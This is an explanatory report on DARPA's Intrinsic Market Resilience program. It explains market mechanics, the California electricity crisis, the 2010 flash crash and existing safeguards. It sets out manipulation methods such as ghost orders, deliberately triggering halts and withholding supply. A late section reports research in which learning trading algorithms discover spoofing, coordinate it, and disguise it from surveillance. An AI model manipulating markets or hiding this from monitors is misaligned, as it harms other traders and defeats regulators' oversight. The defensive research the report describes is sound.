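# DARPA's plan to use AI to find weaknesses in financial and energy markets

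## What DARPA is asking for, and how electronic markets work

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the US Department of Defense agency that pays outside teams to do high-risk research. In 2026 it opened Intrinsic Market Resilience (IMR), a program on the rules of electronic markets. DARPA wants software that can model how a market works, search that model for weaknesses a hostile participant could exploit, and recommend rule changes to remove them. The program's public page, *Intrinsic Market Resilience*, lists equities (company shares), bonds, energy and cloud computing resources among the markets concerned.

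DARPA is concerned with "adversaries who wish to cause chaos", whose goal differs from that of ordinary market manipulators. *DARPA Signals Upcoming AI Research Program Focused on Market Resilience*, an OrangeSlices AI article for government contractors, describes the adversaries' goal as disruption rather than financial gain. It adds that DARPA does not believe existing regulation and compliance efforts solve the problem.

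The plan relies on two kinds of software. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text, would read the documents that define a market, such as regulatory filings and technical specifications, and help turn them into a formal model, which is a description precise enough for a computer to run and to prove things about. An automated reasoning engine would then try either to prove that the modeled market stays sound under any sequence of permitted orders or to find a sequence that breaks it.

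### Timetable and people

In its first notice, of August 11, 2026, DARPA (2026) spoke of protecting "essential economic sectors against devastating attacks". It released the formal solicitation, DARPA-PS-26-138, on September 24 and briefed interested teams at a "proposers day" in Arlington, Virginia, on October 1. Abstracts were due on October 22. Full proposals are due on December 7, and only teams that DARPA has invited based on their abstracts may submit one. Most of these dates come from The Vanguard USA's *DARPA IMR program targets weaknesses in market designs*, an October press report based on DARPA's slides and its question-and-answer document. So far, IMR consists of a plan and one small preliminary study.

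The Vanguard USA found no independent coverage of the program in October. That changed in November, when Business Insider interviewed the program manager, Matthew Wilding. The Romanian business outlet Capital relayed the interview in *Pentagonul dezvoltă un sistem AI pentru protejarea piețelor financiare*. In Capital's account, Wilding said that recent advances in AI and automated reasoning offer new means of defense, but conceded that attackers can use the same technology.

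Wilding works in the Information Processing Techniques Office, one of DARPA's six technical offices. In May, DARPA (2026) revived that name for the former Information Innovation Office and gave the office the task of analyzing "complex megasystems" such as supply chains and power grids. According to DARPA's *About the Information Processing Techniques Office*, this work aims to build models that reveal hidden risks in a large connected system and show where to intervene. IMR seems to apply the same idea to markets.

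The method also fits Wilding's career. He came to DARPA in 2022 from the aerospace company Collins, according to his agency biography, DARPA's *Matthew Wilding*. At Collins he led the machine-checked verification of a separation kernel, software that keeps programs on one processor from interfering with each other. A computer confirmed each step of a mathematical proof that the kernel behaves correctly. Engineers have long used such proofs for chips and aircraft electronics. IMR would apply them to an exchange's rulebook, which lawyers and market specialists wrote for human readers.

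### What counts as an attack

At the October briefing, Wilding distinguished IMR from two related problems. The first is network attacks through malware, phishing, or denial of service (flooding a computer with traffic until it stops responding). The second is investor protection, which covers offenses such as insider trading (trading on confidential information) and wash sales (trades with the same person on both sides, made to fake activity).

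IMR targets abuse of a market's public interface, the ordinary channel through which any admitted participant sends orders or bids. The Vanguard USA gives four examples from the slides. An attacker might create an artificial shortage or send a "ghost order", which the sender never intends to trade. An attacker might also deliberately set off a circuit breaker, the rule that halts or limits trading when prices move too far too fast. The fourth example is "distributed mispricing", which presumably means wrong prices across several trading venues at once.

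A market can be "public" in this sense and still have entry requirements. A person needs little more than a brokerage account to trade on a stock exchange, while a wholesale electricity market requires participants to register and post collateral. But once inside, an attacker of the kind DARPA describes does not steal passwords or break into computers.

IMR is harder to separate from investor protection than from hacking. People who commit wash sales also use the ordinary channel, and spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them in order to mislead others, is already an offense in the United States. The difference seems to be the kind of harm. IMR is concerned with markets that halt, run short, or produce prices nobody can rely on, while an insider trader takes money from other investors but leaves the market working.

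An earlier DARPA effort looked at a wider range of attacks on markets. Slashdot's *Pentagon Turns To High-Speed Traders To Fortify Markets Against Cyberattack* summarizes a 2017 Wall Street Journal story on that effort, whose scenarios included crippling a widely used payroll system, injecting false information into stock-data feeds, and flooding the stock market with fake sell orders. The first two involve hacking, and only the third would clearly fall within IMR's scope.

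### The order book

Most stock exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, the list of buy and sell orders waiting for a partner. Here is a small one for an imaginary share:

| Side | Price | Shares | Trader | Time of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.03 | 400 | Dan | 9:45:02 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 300 | Carla | 9:45:07 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 100 | Ben | 9:45:01 |
| Buy | $10.00 | 200 | Eve | 9:45:03 |
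| Buy | $9.99 | 500 | Finn | 9:45:00 |

The highest price any buyer will pay, $10.00, is the best bid, and the lowest price any seller will take, $10.02, is the best offer. Nobody trades yet because the best bid is below the best offer.

Now a market order arrives to buy 250 shares. A market order trades at once at whatever price is available. The exchange starts with the sellers asking the lowest price and, among those asking the same price, takes the earliest order first, a rule called price-time priority. Ben therefore sells his 100 shares at $10.02, and Carla, whose order came six seconds later, sells 150 of her 300 at the same price.

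The next order is a limit order, which sets the worst price the trader will accept. In this case, the trader wants to buy 400 shares at no more than $10.02. The buyer gets Carla's remaining 150 shares. Dan is asking $10.03, which is above the limit, so a buy order for the other 250 shares stays in the book at $10.02. It is now the best bid, two cents above the previous one.

The price of a pegged order moves automatically with a reference price. If Finn had told the exchange to keep his order one cent below the best bid instead of fixing his price at $9.99, the exchange would have raised his order to $10.01 when the best bid rose from $10.00 to $10.02. A single new order can shift many pegged orders, and the exchange needs a rule for each awkward case. For example, the reference price may vanish because the last ordinary buy order is gone, or a peg may raise a buy order to a price at which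 a seller is already waiting. Each order type is simple enough to describe by itself, but problems tend to come from combinations, which multiply quickly as an exchange adds types. DARPA's preliminary study of Nasdaq's rules found a weakness involving an unusual use of a pegged order.

Participants can usually cancel a waiting order, often at no charge, because dealers who quote prices have to be able to change them when news arrives. This also makes ghost orders possible. For example, a trader enters an order to sell 50,000 shares at $10.06, far enough above the current price that it is unlikely to be filled soon. Other traders see the large supply of shares and lower their own prices, and then the trader cancels the order. DARPA links the flash crash of 2010, in which US share prices plunged within minutes, to orders of this sort.

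### A flaw in the rules and a bug in the code

An imaginary exchange has a simple circuit breaker. Its rules require a five-minute halt whenever a share trades 10 percent or more below that morning's opening price. One share opened at $100.

Suppose first that a programmer typed 1 percent instead of 10. The exchange then halts trading at $99. This is a software bug because the code doesn't follow the rule. A tester who compares the code with the rule will find the mistake, and the exchange can correct it without changing the rule.

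Even if the code is perfect, one participant can halt trading for everybody. Suppose that at a quiet moment the book holds only two buy orders, one for 10 shares at $99 and one for 500 shares at $89. A participant sends a market order to sell 11 shares. Ten trade at $99 and the eleventh at $89. That last price is 11 percent below the $100 opening price, so the exchange halts trading. The participant has lost $21 relative to the opening price. When trading resumes, the same participant can sell one more share at $89 and halt it again.

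Every computer in this second story worked as intended, so a tester who compared the code with the rule would find nothing wrong. The weakness is in the market design, the rules for who may submit which orders and how the exchange matches and prices them. Only a different rule would remove it, such as one that makes the exchange wait to see whether the low price lasts. US exchanges already do something similar, pausing trading in a share only after its quotes have stayed at a price limit for 15 seconds.

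The example is also relevant to DARPA's interest in attackers who do not seek a profit. A trader out to make money has no obvious reason to pay $21 for a five-minute halt, so a rule-writer who considers only profit-seeking traders may never think of the case. But $21 is a very low price for someone who wants the market shut. Real markets are much harder to stop than this one, and IMR's tools would have to find out whether any of them has a comparable weakness.

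### Electricity auctions

An order book runs continuously, and each trade has its own price. Much of the wholesale electricity in the United States instead trades through auctions that grid operators hold for each hour of the following day. Power plants offer a quantity at a price. The operator accepts offers from the lowest price to the highest until it has covered demand, and every accepted plant receives the price of the last accepted offer.

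Say demand for one hour is 1,000 megawatts (MW), and the plants make these offers:

| Plant | Quantity offered | Price per MW for the hour | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 300 MW | $0 | 300 MW |
| Nuclear | 300 MW | $10 | 600 MW |
| Gas A | 300 MW | $40 | 900 MW |
| Gas B | 200 MW | $70 | 1,100 MW |
| Oil | 200 MW | $200 | 1,300 MW |

The operator accepts the first three offers in full and 100 MW from Gas B. Gas B is the last plant accepted, so every plant receives its price of $70, including the wind farm that asked for nothing, and buyers pay $70,000 in total. Under this single price, a plant too small to move the market does best by offering power at what it costs to produce. If each plant received only what it asked for, it would try to guess the highest price the operator would accept and ask for slightly less.

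A plant that can move the market price can earn more by selling less. Suppose Gas A falsely reports that 200 of its 300 MW are out of service. The cheaper plants and Gas B now supply only 900 MW between them, so the operator has to call on the oil plant, and the price for everyone rises to $200. Buyers pay $200,000. If Gas A's power costs $40 per MW to produce, its owner earned $9,000 before the false report (300 MW at a margin of $30) and earns $16,000 after it (100 MW at a margin of $160).

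So in this auction, unlike in the circuit breaker example, a profiteer and a saboteur could make the same move, withholding supply. Grid operators employ monitors to look for this. But a saboteur could keep withdrawing supply even after it stops being profitable. Electricity is costly to store, and most households do not use less when the hourly price rises, so when offers fall short of demand, the operator has to cut customers off. Artificial shortages contributed to blackouts in California in 2000 and 2001, the other historical case that DARPA cites.

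Real auctions are more complicated than the table shows. Prices differ from place to place when power lines are full, and trading close to the hour of delivery corrects the previous day's plan. Each of these arrangements has its own rules, and a participant can take part in several at once.

### Cloud computing

Cloud companies rent out computers over the internet, mostly at listed prices. They also sell spare capacity at a discount. Prices for this capacity change with supply and demand, and the companies can take the machines back at short notice (two minutes, in Amazon's case). Until 2017, Amazon sold its spare capacity in something close to an auction. Customers named the most they would pay, and those who named at least the current price got machines. Amazon now adjusts the price itself, and more gradually. A buyer with a large budget could still, in principle, rent spare machines solely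 to keep others from using them.

The cloud computing market may be the hardest on DARPA's list for a tool that starts from written rules. The Nasdaq study used filings from the website of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, but cloud companies have no comparable duty to publish how they set their prices.

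## The two market failures DARPA cites

In October slides described by The Vanguard USA, DARPA links the California electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001 to fake power transactions and the flash crash of May 6, 2010, to ghost orders. Both explanations have some support, but regulators and economists found other causes at least as important.

### California's new electricity market

California passed a law in 1996 to let competition set the price of wholesale electricity, and the new market opened in April 1998. The state's two largest utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) and Southern California Edison, soon sold most of their fossil-fuel plants. From then on they had to buy much of their customers' electricity from other companies.

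Two organizations ran the market. The Power Exchange held an auction for each hour of the following day, and about 85 percent of electricity sales went through it. The Independent System Operator ran the transmission grid. Because supply and use on a grid have to match at every moment, it also held a real-time market to buy any power still needed at the last minute.

Companies that wanted to use the grid had to send the grid operator a schedule in which supply equaled expected use. But a company that didn't follow its schedule paid no penalty (Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak, 2002, *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*). It only had to buy or sell the difference at the real-time price.

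The grid operator also had to manage crowded power lines. If too many companies wanted to send electricity from north to south, it charged those companies and paid others to schedule electricity from south to north. A northward flow of 100 MW cancels a southward flow of 100 MW, so the payments relieved the crowding as long as the electricity actually flowed.

Most households and businesses noticed none of this because the state had frozen retail prices while the utilities paid off old investments. When the wholesale price of electricity was below the retail price, the utilities used the difference to pay off those investments. If the wholesale price rose above the retail price, they would lose money on every unit they sold, and their customers would have no reason to use less.

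### How traders exploited the rules

Traders at the energy company Enron gave their schemes nicknames, which investigators later found in company e-mails. Energy Risk's *Enron's California schemes haunt regulators 15 years later* describes several, including "Fat Boy", in which a company overstated how much electricity its customers would use. Suppose the customers need 500 MW, but the company schedules 800 MW of supply for 800 MW of use. The schedule balances on paper, but the customers take only 500 MW, and the grid operator pays the company the real-time price for the other 300.

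In the "Death Star" strategy, a company collected congestion payments without relieving any congestion. It scheduled electricity against the crowded direction on the grid operator's lines. At the same time, it scheduled the same amount back to the starting point over lines the operator did not control, so the two schedules canceled out.

In "Ricochet", a company disguised where electricity came from. It scheduled Californian electricity out of the state a day ahead and brought it back in real time as an import. The grid operator capped the price it paid in its own market but sometimes paid more for imports when it ran short.

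The Los Angeles Times' *FERC Says Enron Exploited Loopholes* summarizes early documents on these schemes from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity markets in most of the United States. According to FERC, nine of Enron's strategies used loopholes in the market's rules, and two others relied on false information. Those two were Fat Boy and "Get Shorty", in which the company sold standby capacity it did not have and hoped to buy it back more cheaply.

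This count is good evidence for DARPA's view that a market's design can be its weak point. Even Fat Boy's false forecast made money only because the market's design attached no cost to missing a forecast.

But the market's operating rules did forbid participants to take unfair advantage of the other rules, and FERC's staff concluded in *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003) that many of the strategies violated this ban. The ban did not prevent the crisis. It is also hard to imagine how a computer model could represent it, because somebody has to decide what counts as unfair.

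The staff's investigation also found a case that fits DARPA's concern better than Enron's best-known schemes do. At Topock, a trading hub on California's border, the energy company Reliant often traded in quick bursts, buying and selling many times the natural gas it needed. This drove up the price, and Reliant sold some of its gas near the peak. Between December 2000 and February 2001, Reliant took part in nearly half of the spot trades in Topock gas on Enron's online trading platform.

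FERC staff estimated that without Reliant's trading, gas would have cost about $8.54 less per million British thermal units (Btu) in December 2000. An older gas plant burns roughly 10 million Btu to produce one megawatt-hour (MWh), so a plant that paid the higher price would have spent about $85 more per MWh. Gas plants often set the price for all electricity sold in the auction, so buyers could also have paid the increase on electricity from dams and nuclear plants. Reliant's permit to sell gas did not explicitly prohibit this trading.

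Other manipulation took place outside the market itself. Five large trading companies admitted that employees had given false prices and volumes to the trade publications that compiled gas price indices. A model of the electricity auction's rules would not have included those publications, even though gas prices affected the clearing price for electricity.

### Prices, blackouts, and an emergency order

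For two years the market worked well, and FERC's staff credited it with saving customers billions of dollars. Then prices jumped in early summer 2000. The table shows the average price on the Power Exchange and Borenstein and colleagues' estimate of what it would have been in a fully competitive market, both in dollars per MWh.

| Month | Price in 1999 | Price in 2000 | Estimated competitive price in 2000 |
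|---|---|---|---|
| May | 24 | 47 | 40 |
| June | 24 | 120 | 54 |
| July | 29 | 106 | 59 |
| August | 32 | 166 | 76 |
| September | 34 | 115 | 77 |
| October | 48 | 102 | 68 |

Wholesale prices rose further in the winter. Because retail prices were frozen, the increase bankrupted PG&E and nearly bankrupted Southern California Edison. The Power Exchange stopped operating in January 2001. The state government bought electricity for the utilities' customers. The Stanford economist James Sweeney put the state's short-term shortfall from these purchases at more than $6 billion.

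California had six days of rolling blackouts between January and May 2001, in which the grid operator had utilities cut off one neighborhood after another for a short time. The blackouts came mostly in months when Californians use much less electricity than in summer. This suggests that the state did not simply have too few power plants, although plants also close for repairs in those months and some small producers had stopped generating because the utilities were not paying them.

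DARPA highlights the federal government's use of the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private companies for national defense, to keep natural gas flowing to PG&E. According to the slides, military and defense facilities needed the gas. The episode shows how trouble in a market can affect the armed forces. But PG&E had trouble getting gas mainly because it was nearly bankrupt and suppliers feared it would not pay them. It was nearly bankrupt because it had to sell electricity for much less than it paid. Manipulation widened that gap, and the retail freeze kept PG&E from raising its prices to close it.

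The slides put the cost of the crisis at $40 billion to $45 billion. The estimate appears to come from Christopher Weare's study for the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), which put the cost at up to $45 billion, according to myMotherLode's *Energy Crisis Costly For State*. That figure covers the whole crisis, so only part of it can be attributed to manipulators. Weare did not blame manipulators alone, either. When PPIC (2003) released the study, it contrasted explanations that name a single culprit with his finding of "broad systemic failure".

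### How much of the price rise was scarcity?

Electricity did become scarcer in 2000. The Congressional Budget Office's *Causes and Lessons of the California Electricity Crisis* (2001) lists growing demand throughout the western states and a loss of hydropower among the causes of the crisis. California had relied on cheap electricity from dams in the Pacific Northwest, and that year there was less of it to buy.

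Borenstein and colleagues tried to separate this scarcity from market power, meaning a seller's ability to raise the price above the competitive level. They had unusually good data, because California had collected technical details on each power plant when the utilities were still regulated monopolies. They used these details to work out what it cost each plant to produce one more MWh. They then calculated what the price would have been in each hour if every company had offered its electricity at cost, and compared that with the actual price.

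Buyers spent $2.04 billion on wholesale electricity in the summer of 1999 and $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. Higher production costs explain 21 percent of the increase. Another 20 percent went to owners of cheap plants, who earn more whenever the most expensive plant needed costs more to run, even in a perfectly competitive auction. Market power accounts for the remaining 59 percent, or about $4.1 billion.

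Scarcity also created the market power, so it was more than the smaller part of the problem. Total demand in the late summer of 2000 was just 6 percent higher than a year earlier, but imports fell by almost half, and California's own fossil-fuel plants had to supply about 10,000 MW on average instead of 5,700. With so many plants already running, a company could often be sure that the grid operator needed its electricity whatever its competitors did. It could then ask for a very high price without making an agreement with other companies or submitting a false schedule.

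Borenstein and colleagues found that sellers behaved in 2000 much as they had in the previous two years. At the same level of demand on California's plants, prices exceeded costs by a similar percentage. The same economists, Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak, had already estimated in *Diagnosing Market Power in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (2000) that market power raised the cost of electricity by about 16 percent. The weakness therefore existed in the calmer years before the crisis, although it had not yet bankrupted anyone.

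These estimates have limits. The data end in October 2000, before the worst prices and the blackouts of 2001. The method also counts every departure from a competitive price as market power, including mistakes by confused sellers. All three economists held posts in the bodies that ran or monitored the market, so they knew it well but also had a stake in how people judged it. Still, they found almost no gap between price and cost in the winter and early spring months of 1999 and 2000, when electricity was plentiful. If the method exaggerated market power, it should have produced a gap then too.

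Buyers also tried to manipulate prices. *Trading Inefficiencies in California's Electricity Markets*, by Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues, examines why prices on the Power Exchange and in the real-time market drifted so far apart from May 2000. Part of the reason was that one large buyer tried to use its size to push prices down. Constantly changing rules made the problem worse, because traders could not count on price gaps lasting long enough to profit from closing them.

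FERC's staff found "significant market manipulation" but named supply shortfalls and a "fatally flawed market design" as the root causes. DARPA is therefore right that the rules failed, though its phrase "fake power transactions" describes only some of what went wrong. A tool like the one IMR wants might well have found the Death Star scheme. It would have needed a much larger model to find the most harmful combination, which involved the auction, the gas market, a dry year in the Northwest, and a retail price that state politicians had frozen.

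### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

The flash crash was over far more quickly. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US stock indices were already down more than 4 percent amid bad economic news from Europe. They then lost another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as fast, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the two responsible regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The CFTC oversees futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date.

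The trouble began with the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was worth somewhat more than $50,000. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall, and it trades in an order book on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. |
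| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 of the contracts, worth $1.9 billion. The E-mini falls 5.1 percent. |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, less than 1 percent of the level that morning. The exchange pauses trading. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to rise. |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60 percent away from those of 2:40. |
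| 3:08 | The E-mini has risen 6.4 percent from its low and is almost back where it started. |

The mutual fund company sold futures to protect shares it already owned, which is common, but its method was unusual. Its program aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how little time had passed. If 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If traders then passed contracts quickly among themselves and volume rose to 80,000, it would try to sell 7,200, even if no new investors wanted to keep them. During the crash, trading volume per minute was nearly eight times higher than earlier in the day.

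Other traders spread the fall from futures to shares by buying the E-mini, which had become cheap, while selling shares or funds that followed the same index. Such trades normally keep prices in the two markets aligned, but on May 6 they also passed some of the selling pressure to the stock market.

The five-second pause seems to have stopped the fall in the E-mini. Many investors leave "stop orders", which tell a broker or an exchange to sell if the price drops to a certain level. One such sale can lower the price enough to trigger another. The Chicago exchange's computers checked for such chains and paused trading if one would have moved the E-mini by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change, or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it did at the start of each day.

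Individual shares had no such common safeguard at the time, and some kept falling after the E-mini had turned. The strangest prices came from "stub quotes". Dealers who had promised to quote prices at all times could do so with a token bid, such as one cent, that they never expected anyone to accept. Once the serious buy orders were gone, sell orders were filled at these prices. Regulators fixed this flaw in the rules later that year by banning stub quotes.

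The rules affected how far the May 6 fall spread and how it ended, but they did not start it. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Bart Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". The joint report's account of the fall does not include spoofing.

### What the high-speed traders did

Many people blamed high-frequency traders, companies whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010, revised several times since) is the most detailed test of this suspicion. The economists worked with the CFTC and received confidential data, including the account behind every E-mini trade on May 6 and the three days before.

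They used the three earlier days to identify accounts that traded a great deal but never built up a large position. They called the busiest of these high-frequency traders and the others market makers, then looked at how both groups behaved during the crash. The two groups together never held more than about 6,000 contracts at any point on the four days, while the mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000, so the traders could pass contracts around but somebody else had to be willing to keep them.

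In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. When only a few buy orders remained at the best price, these traders tended to fill those orders first and then set a lower price. On a calm day this speeds up a small price change by a few milliseconds, but on May 6 it happened repeatedly in the same direction, leaving slower market makers with contracts that were losing value.

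The final version, published in the *Journal of Finance*, is more cautious. Kirilenko and colleagues report that the relationship between high-frequency traders' holdings and prices stayed the same during the crash, but that market makers' behavior changed. Both versions are consistent with a crash in which nearly everyone followed their usual strategy, so there need not have been an attacker.

Even the role of the large sale is open to some doubt. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund company's program never sent orders designed to trade immediately. As Kirilenko and colleagues note, the economists Menkveld and Yueshen later examined the program's orders and found that half were designed to do so.

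### The dispute over Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his home in London. The US government accused him of spoofing in the E-mini on many days, including May 6, 2010. The CFTC's complaint (2015) described a program that usually placed four to six very large sell orders at once, each at a different price. It kept moving the orders with the market so that they stayed visible to others but were unlikely to trade.

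According to a later court order summarized by Hedgeweek, these orders were worth $170 million to more than $200 million on May 6, or 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders in the book. The program ran for over four hours that day and changed its orders more than 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts traded. In the criminal complaint, which Themis Trading quotes, the government counted each contract every time its order changed. By that measure, Sarao modified over 20 million contracts, more than everyone else in the market combined.

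Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016. That month he also settled the civil case, and a court ordered him to pay a $25.7 million penalty and hand over another $12.9 million, as the CFTC announced in *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). He admitted manipulating prices on at least 12 days and contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders on May 6.

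The argument that Sarao helped cause the crash relies on this imbalance, which may have led other traders to withdraw their buy orders, leaving nobody to absorb the large sale. Terrence Hendershott, a finance professor at Berkeley who served as an expert for the CFTC, took roughly this view. In his report, quoted in FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*, he wrote that Sarao's program contributed to the market conditions that regulators blamed for the loss of buyers.

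Another study titled *The Flash Crash*, by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), came to the opposite conclusion. The three professors, including former SEC commissioner Joseph Grundfest, examined trading down to the millisecond. They found it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash, or that he could have foreseen it. According to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, they attributed the crash to a large, badly executed sale in a market that was already under strain.

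The timing supports the professors, because Sarao canceled his large orders at 2:40, more than five minutes before the E-mini stopped falling. He also admitted to manipulation on at least 11 other days, none of which had a crash like the one on May 6. His guilty plea is not conclusive, since a defendant who wants a settlement has good reason to accept the government's account.

But the two positions conflict less than they seem to. The government claimed that Sarao contributed to the conditions before the crash, while Aldrich and colleagues denied that he caused the crash itself. Their explanation allows for "prevailing market conditions", which surely included fake orders that made up a fifth or more of the selling side. It is hard to say how much worse those orders made things, because the account-level data are confidential, and Kirilenko and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the CFTC had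 closed academic access to them.

DARPA's example is therefore weaker than the slides suggest if it is meant to show that spoofing caused the flash crash. It better illustrates how little such an operation can cost. According to Capital, DARPA stresses that the sell orders cost nothing to place, and one man used them to fill a large part of the order book for one of the most important futures in the world.

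Both cases also differ from the threat IMR is meant to address, because the manipulators wanted money. Sarao made more than $40 million from his trading, according to the CFTC's original complaint (National Law Review, 2015). He made it over several years, so he needed the market to keep working. FERC's staff put Enron's speculative profits from its online platform at over $500 million in 2000 and 2001. In one case Enron moved the price of physical gas by only about 10 cents per million Btu, first up and then down, and earned more than $3 million on financial contracts tied to that price. Enron was willing to lose money in the physical market because its profits in the larger financial market exceeded those losses.

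## Could a hostile state disrupt a market by trading in it?

A manipulator who trades for profit has to spend less on moving a price than the move earns. DARPA is worried about a government that wants the disruption itself and can treat its trading losses as the cost of an operation. Those losses can be much smaller than the sums it trades. A state that sells $100 million of shares at an average of 2 percent below their value loses $2 million and gets $98 million back in cash.

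To disrupt a market by trading in it, a hostile state needs an account, probably in somebody else's name. Its orders have to get past the market's safeguards and do harm that lasts after the trading stops. AI could reduce the work of finding such orders. According to Capital, the growing number of electronic markets and participants adds to the risk, and AI may make weaknesses easier to exploit.

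The evidence for these steps is uneven. The flash crash and the California crisis show that ordinary orders and bids can contribute to serious harm, and money launderers routinely get around identity checks. There is much less evidence that AI can find unknown weaknesses in a market's rules. DARPA's Nasdaq study found one, but people wrote the model by hand. There is hardly any public evidence that a government has tried to disrupt a market this way.

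An accident in 2012 gives some idea of how much disruption a trader can cause if it ignores its losses. Faulty software at Knight Capital, a large US broker, flooded the stock market with unintended orders for about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, and the SEC later found that Knight's trades had contributed to price moves of more than 5 percent in 75 stocks. The market as a whole kept working, so the disruption was limited for such a large loss. A deliberate attacker would presumably choose its orders more carefully.

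### What the existing safeguards would stop

US markets already have many defenses against extreme prices and reckless traders. These are the main thresholds:

| Safeguard | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Price band for a single share | 5 percent above or below the average price of the past five minutes for most large companies, 10 percent for most others |
| Market-wide halt | 15 minutes when the S&P 500 is 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent; the rest of the day at 20 percent |
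| Broker checks | Credit or capital limits that each broker sets in advance |
| Position limits on futures | For 25 physical commodities, including natural gas, at most 25 percent of the estimated deliverable supply as delivery approaches |
| Credit in electricity markets | At most $50 million per company without collateral |
| Price cap on electricity offers | $1,000 per MWh, or up to $2,000 if the seller can prove costs that high |
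| Identity checks | Brokers must identify anyone who owns 25 percent or more of a company that opens an account |
| Registration of large traders | 2 million shares or $20 million in one day |

Price bands and halts work whatever the trader's motive. The exchange rejects trades outside the band, so a large company's shares should no longer sell for one cent, as some did in 2010. But the band follows recent prices, so it can move down too if a fall lasts more than a few minutes. The market-wide halt covers slower falls because it is based on the drop from the previous day's close. It stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and the market reopened each time.

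However, a halt is a success for an attacker who wants a market closed. Pauses in some securities can also disrupt trading in others. On August 24, 2015, price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds, and dealers struggled to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a study of AI trading software, notes that an SEC rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed a preset limit before they reach the exchange. This would stop a small account from placing enormous orders. But the limit mainly protects the broker from customers who can't pay, and a customer with a government's money can. Each broker also sees only the orders that pass through it.

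Position limits restrict how much a trader may hold, which makes it harder to corner a commodity. They do little about orders that are never filled, such as Sarao's fake sell orders.

A foreign government would have to control a power plant before it could withhold electricity from the market, and the US government can block foreign purchases of companies on security grounds. Traders without plants can take part in many of the electricity auctions, but they cannot take physical supply off the grid. The cap on offer prices limits how much a shortage can cost buyers, but it does not require plants to run.

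Identity checks stop a sanctioned government from opening an account in its own name, but they are less effective against a company with a respectable owner on paper. David Dewhurst manages DARPA's Anticipatory and Adaptive Anti-Money Laundering program, in which some teams invent laundering schemes and others try to detect them. In a DARPA podcast interview, *The Economics Aficionado* (2026), he argued that new compliance procedures mostly lead people to find new ways around them.

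The law is the last defense. The SEC, the CFTC and FERC all ban manipulation, and regulators and exchanges monitor trading for it. None of the three has to prove that the manipulator made money. The SEC's and FERC's main rules prohibit deception, and the ban on spoofing in futures covers orders that a trader places intending to cancel them before they are filled. DARPA's hypothetical attacker could therefore break the same laws as Sarao while losing money on every trade.

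Enforcement depends on traders having a profit motive. FERC can impose fines of more than $1.5 million per violation per day, which matters to a company that wants to stay in business but not to an official in a country that doesn't extradite its citizens. A monitor who looks for traders who gained from a strange price may overlook one who lost money. Investigations are also slow. Sarao stayed free for years even though he traded under his own name.

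### Algorithms that learn to manipulate

Trading software can learn to manipulate a market without being told to. The Oxford doctoral thesis *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025) models a dealer who leaves trading decisions to a learning algorithm. The algorithm can place ordinary buy and sell orders but has no explicit option to manipulate the market. Its goal is to earn as much as possible without building up a risky holding of shares.

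The algorithm can still discover the ghost-order trick, because a false surplus of orders on one side of the book helps the dealer complete a trade on the other. García Arenas worked out when this is the dealer's best strategy and checked those conditions against Nasdaq order data for companies including Apple and Tesla. He concluded that algorithms will learn to manipulate Nasdaq's order book. When he extended the model to two dealers, their algorithms could learn to coordinate the manipulation.

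This is a mathematical prediction about any algorithm that finds the best strategy, and he did not test it by letting one trade on Nasdaq. The less the dealer minds the risk of holding shares, the more often the algorithm manipulates. This is relevant to DARPA's attacker because an attacker indifferent to losses would mind that risk even less, though its goal would also differ from the dealer's.

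Simulations provide similar evidence. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes one in which a trading program whose only goal was profit discovered spoofing, provided it could place and cancel limit orders. In another, a program learned to spoof and to make the result look like a dealer's normal business, which would make it harder for surveillance to detect. Both programs rediscovered a well-known trick by trial and error, so these simulations do not show whether software can find a weakness that nobody knows about.

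### Simulated markets full of AI traders

AI could also change how a market reacts to an attacker's orders, because many accounts that rely on the same few LLMs may all sell at once. The brokerage Robinhood reported that AI agents were already trading in more than 150,000 of its accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena.

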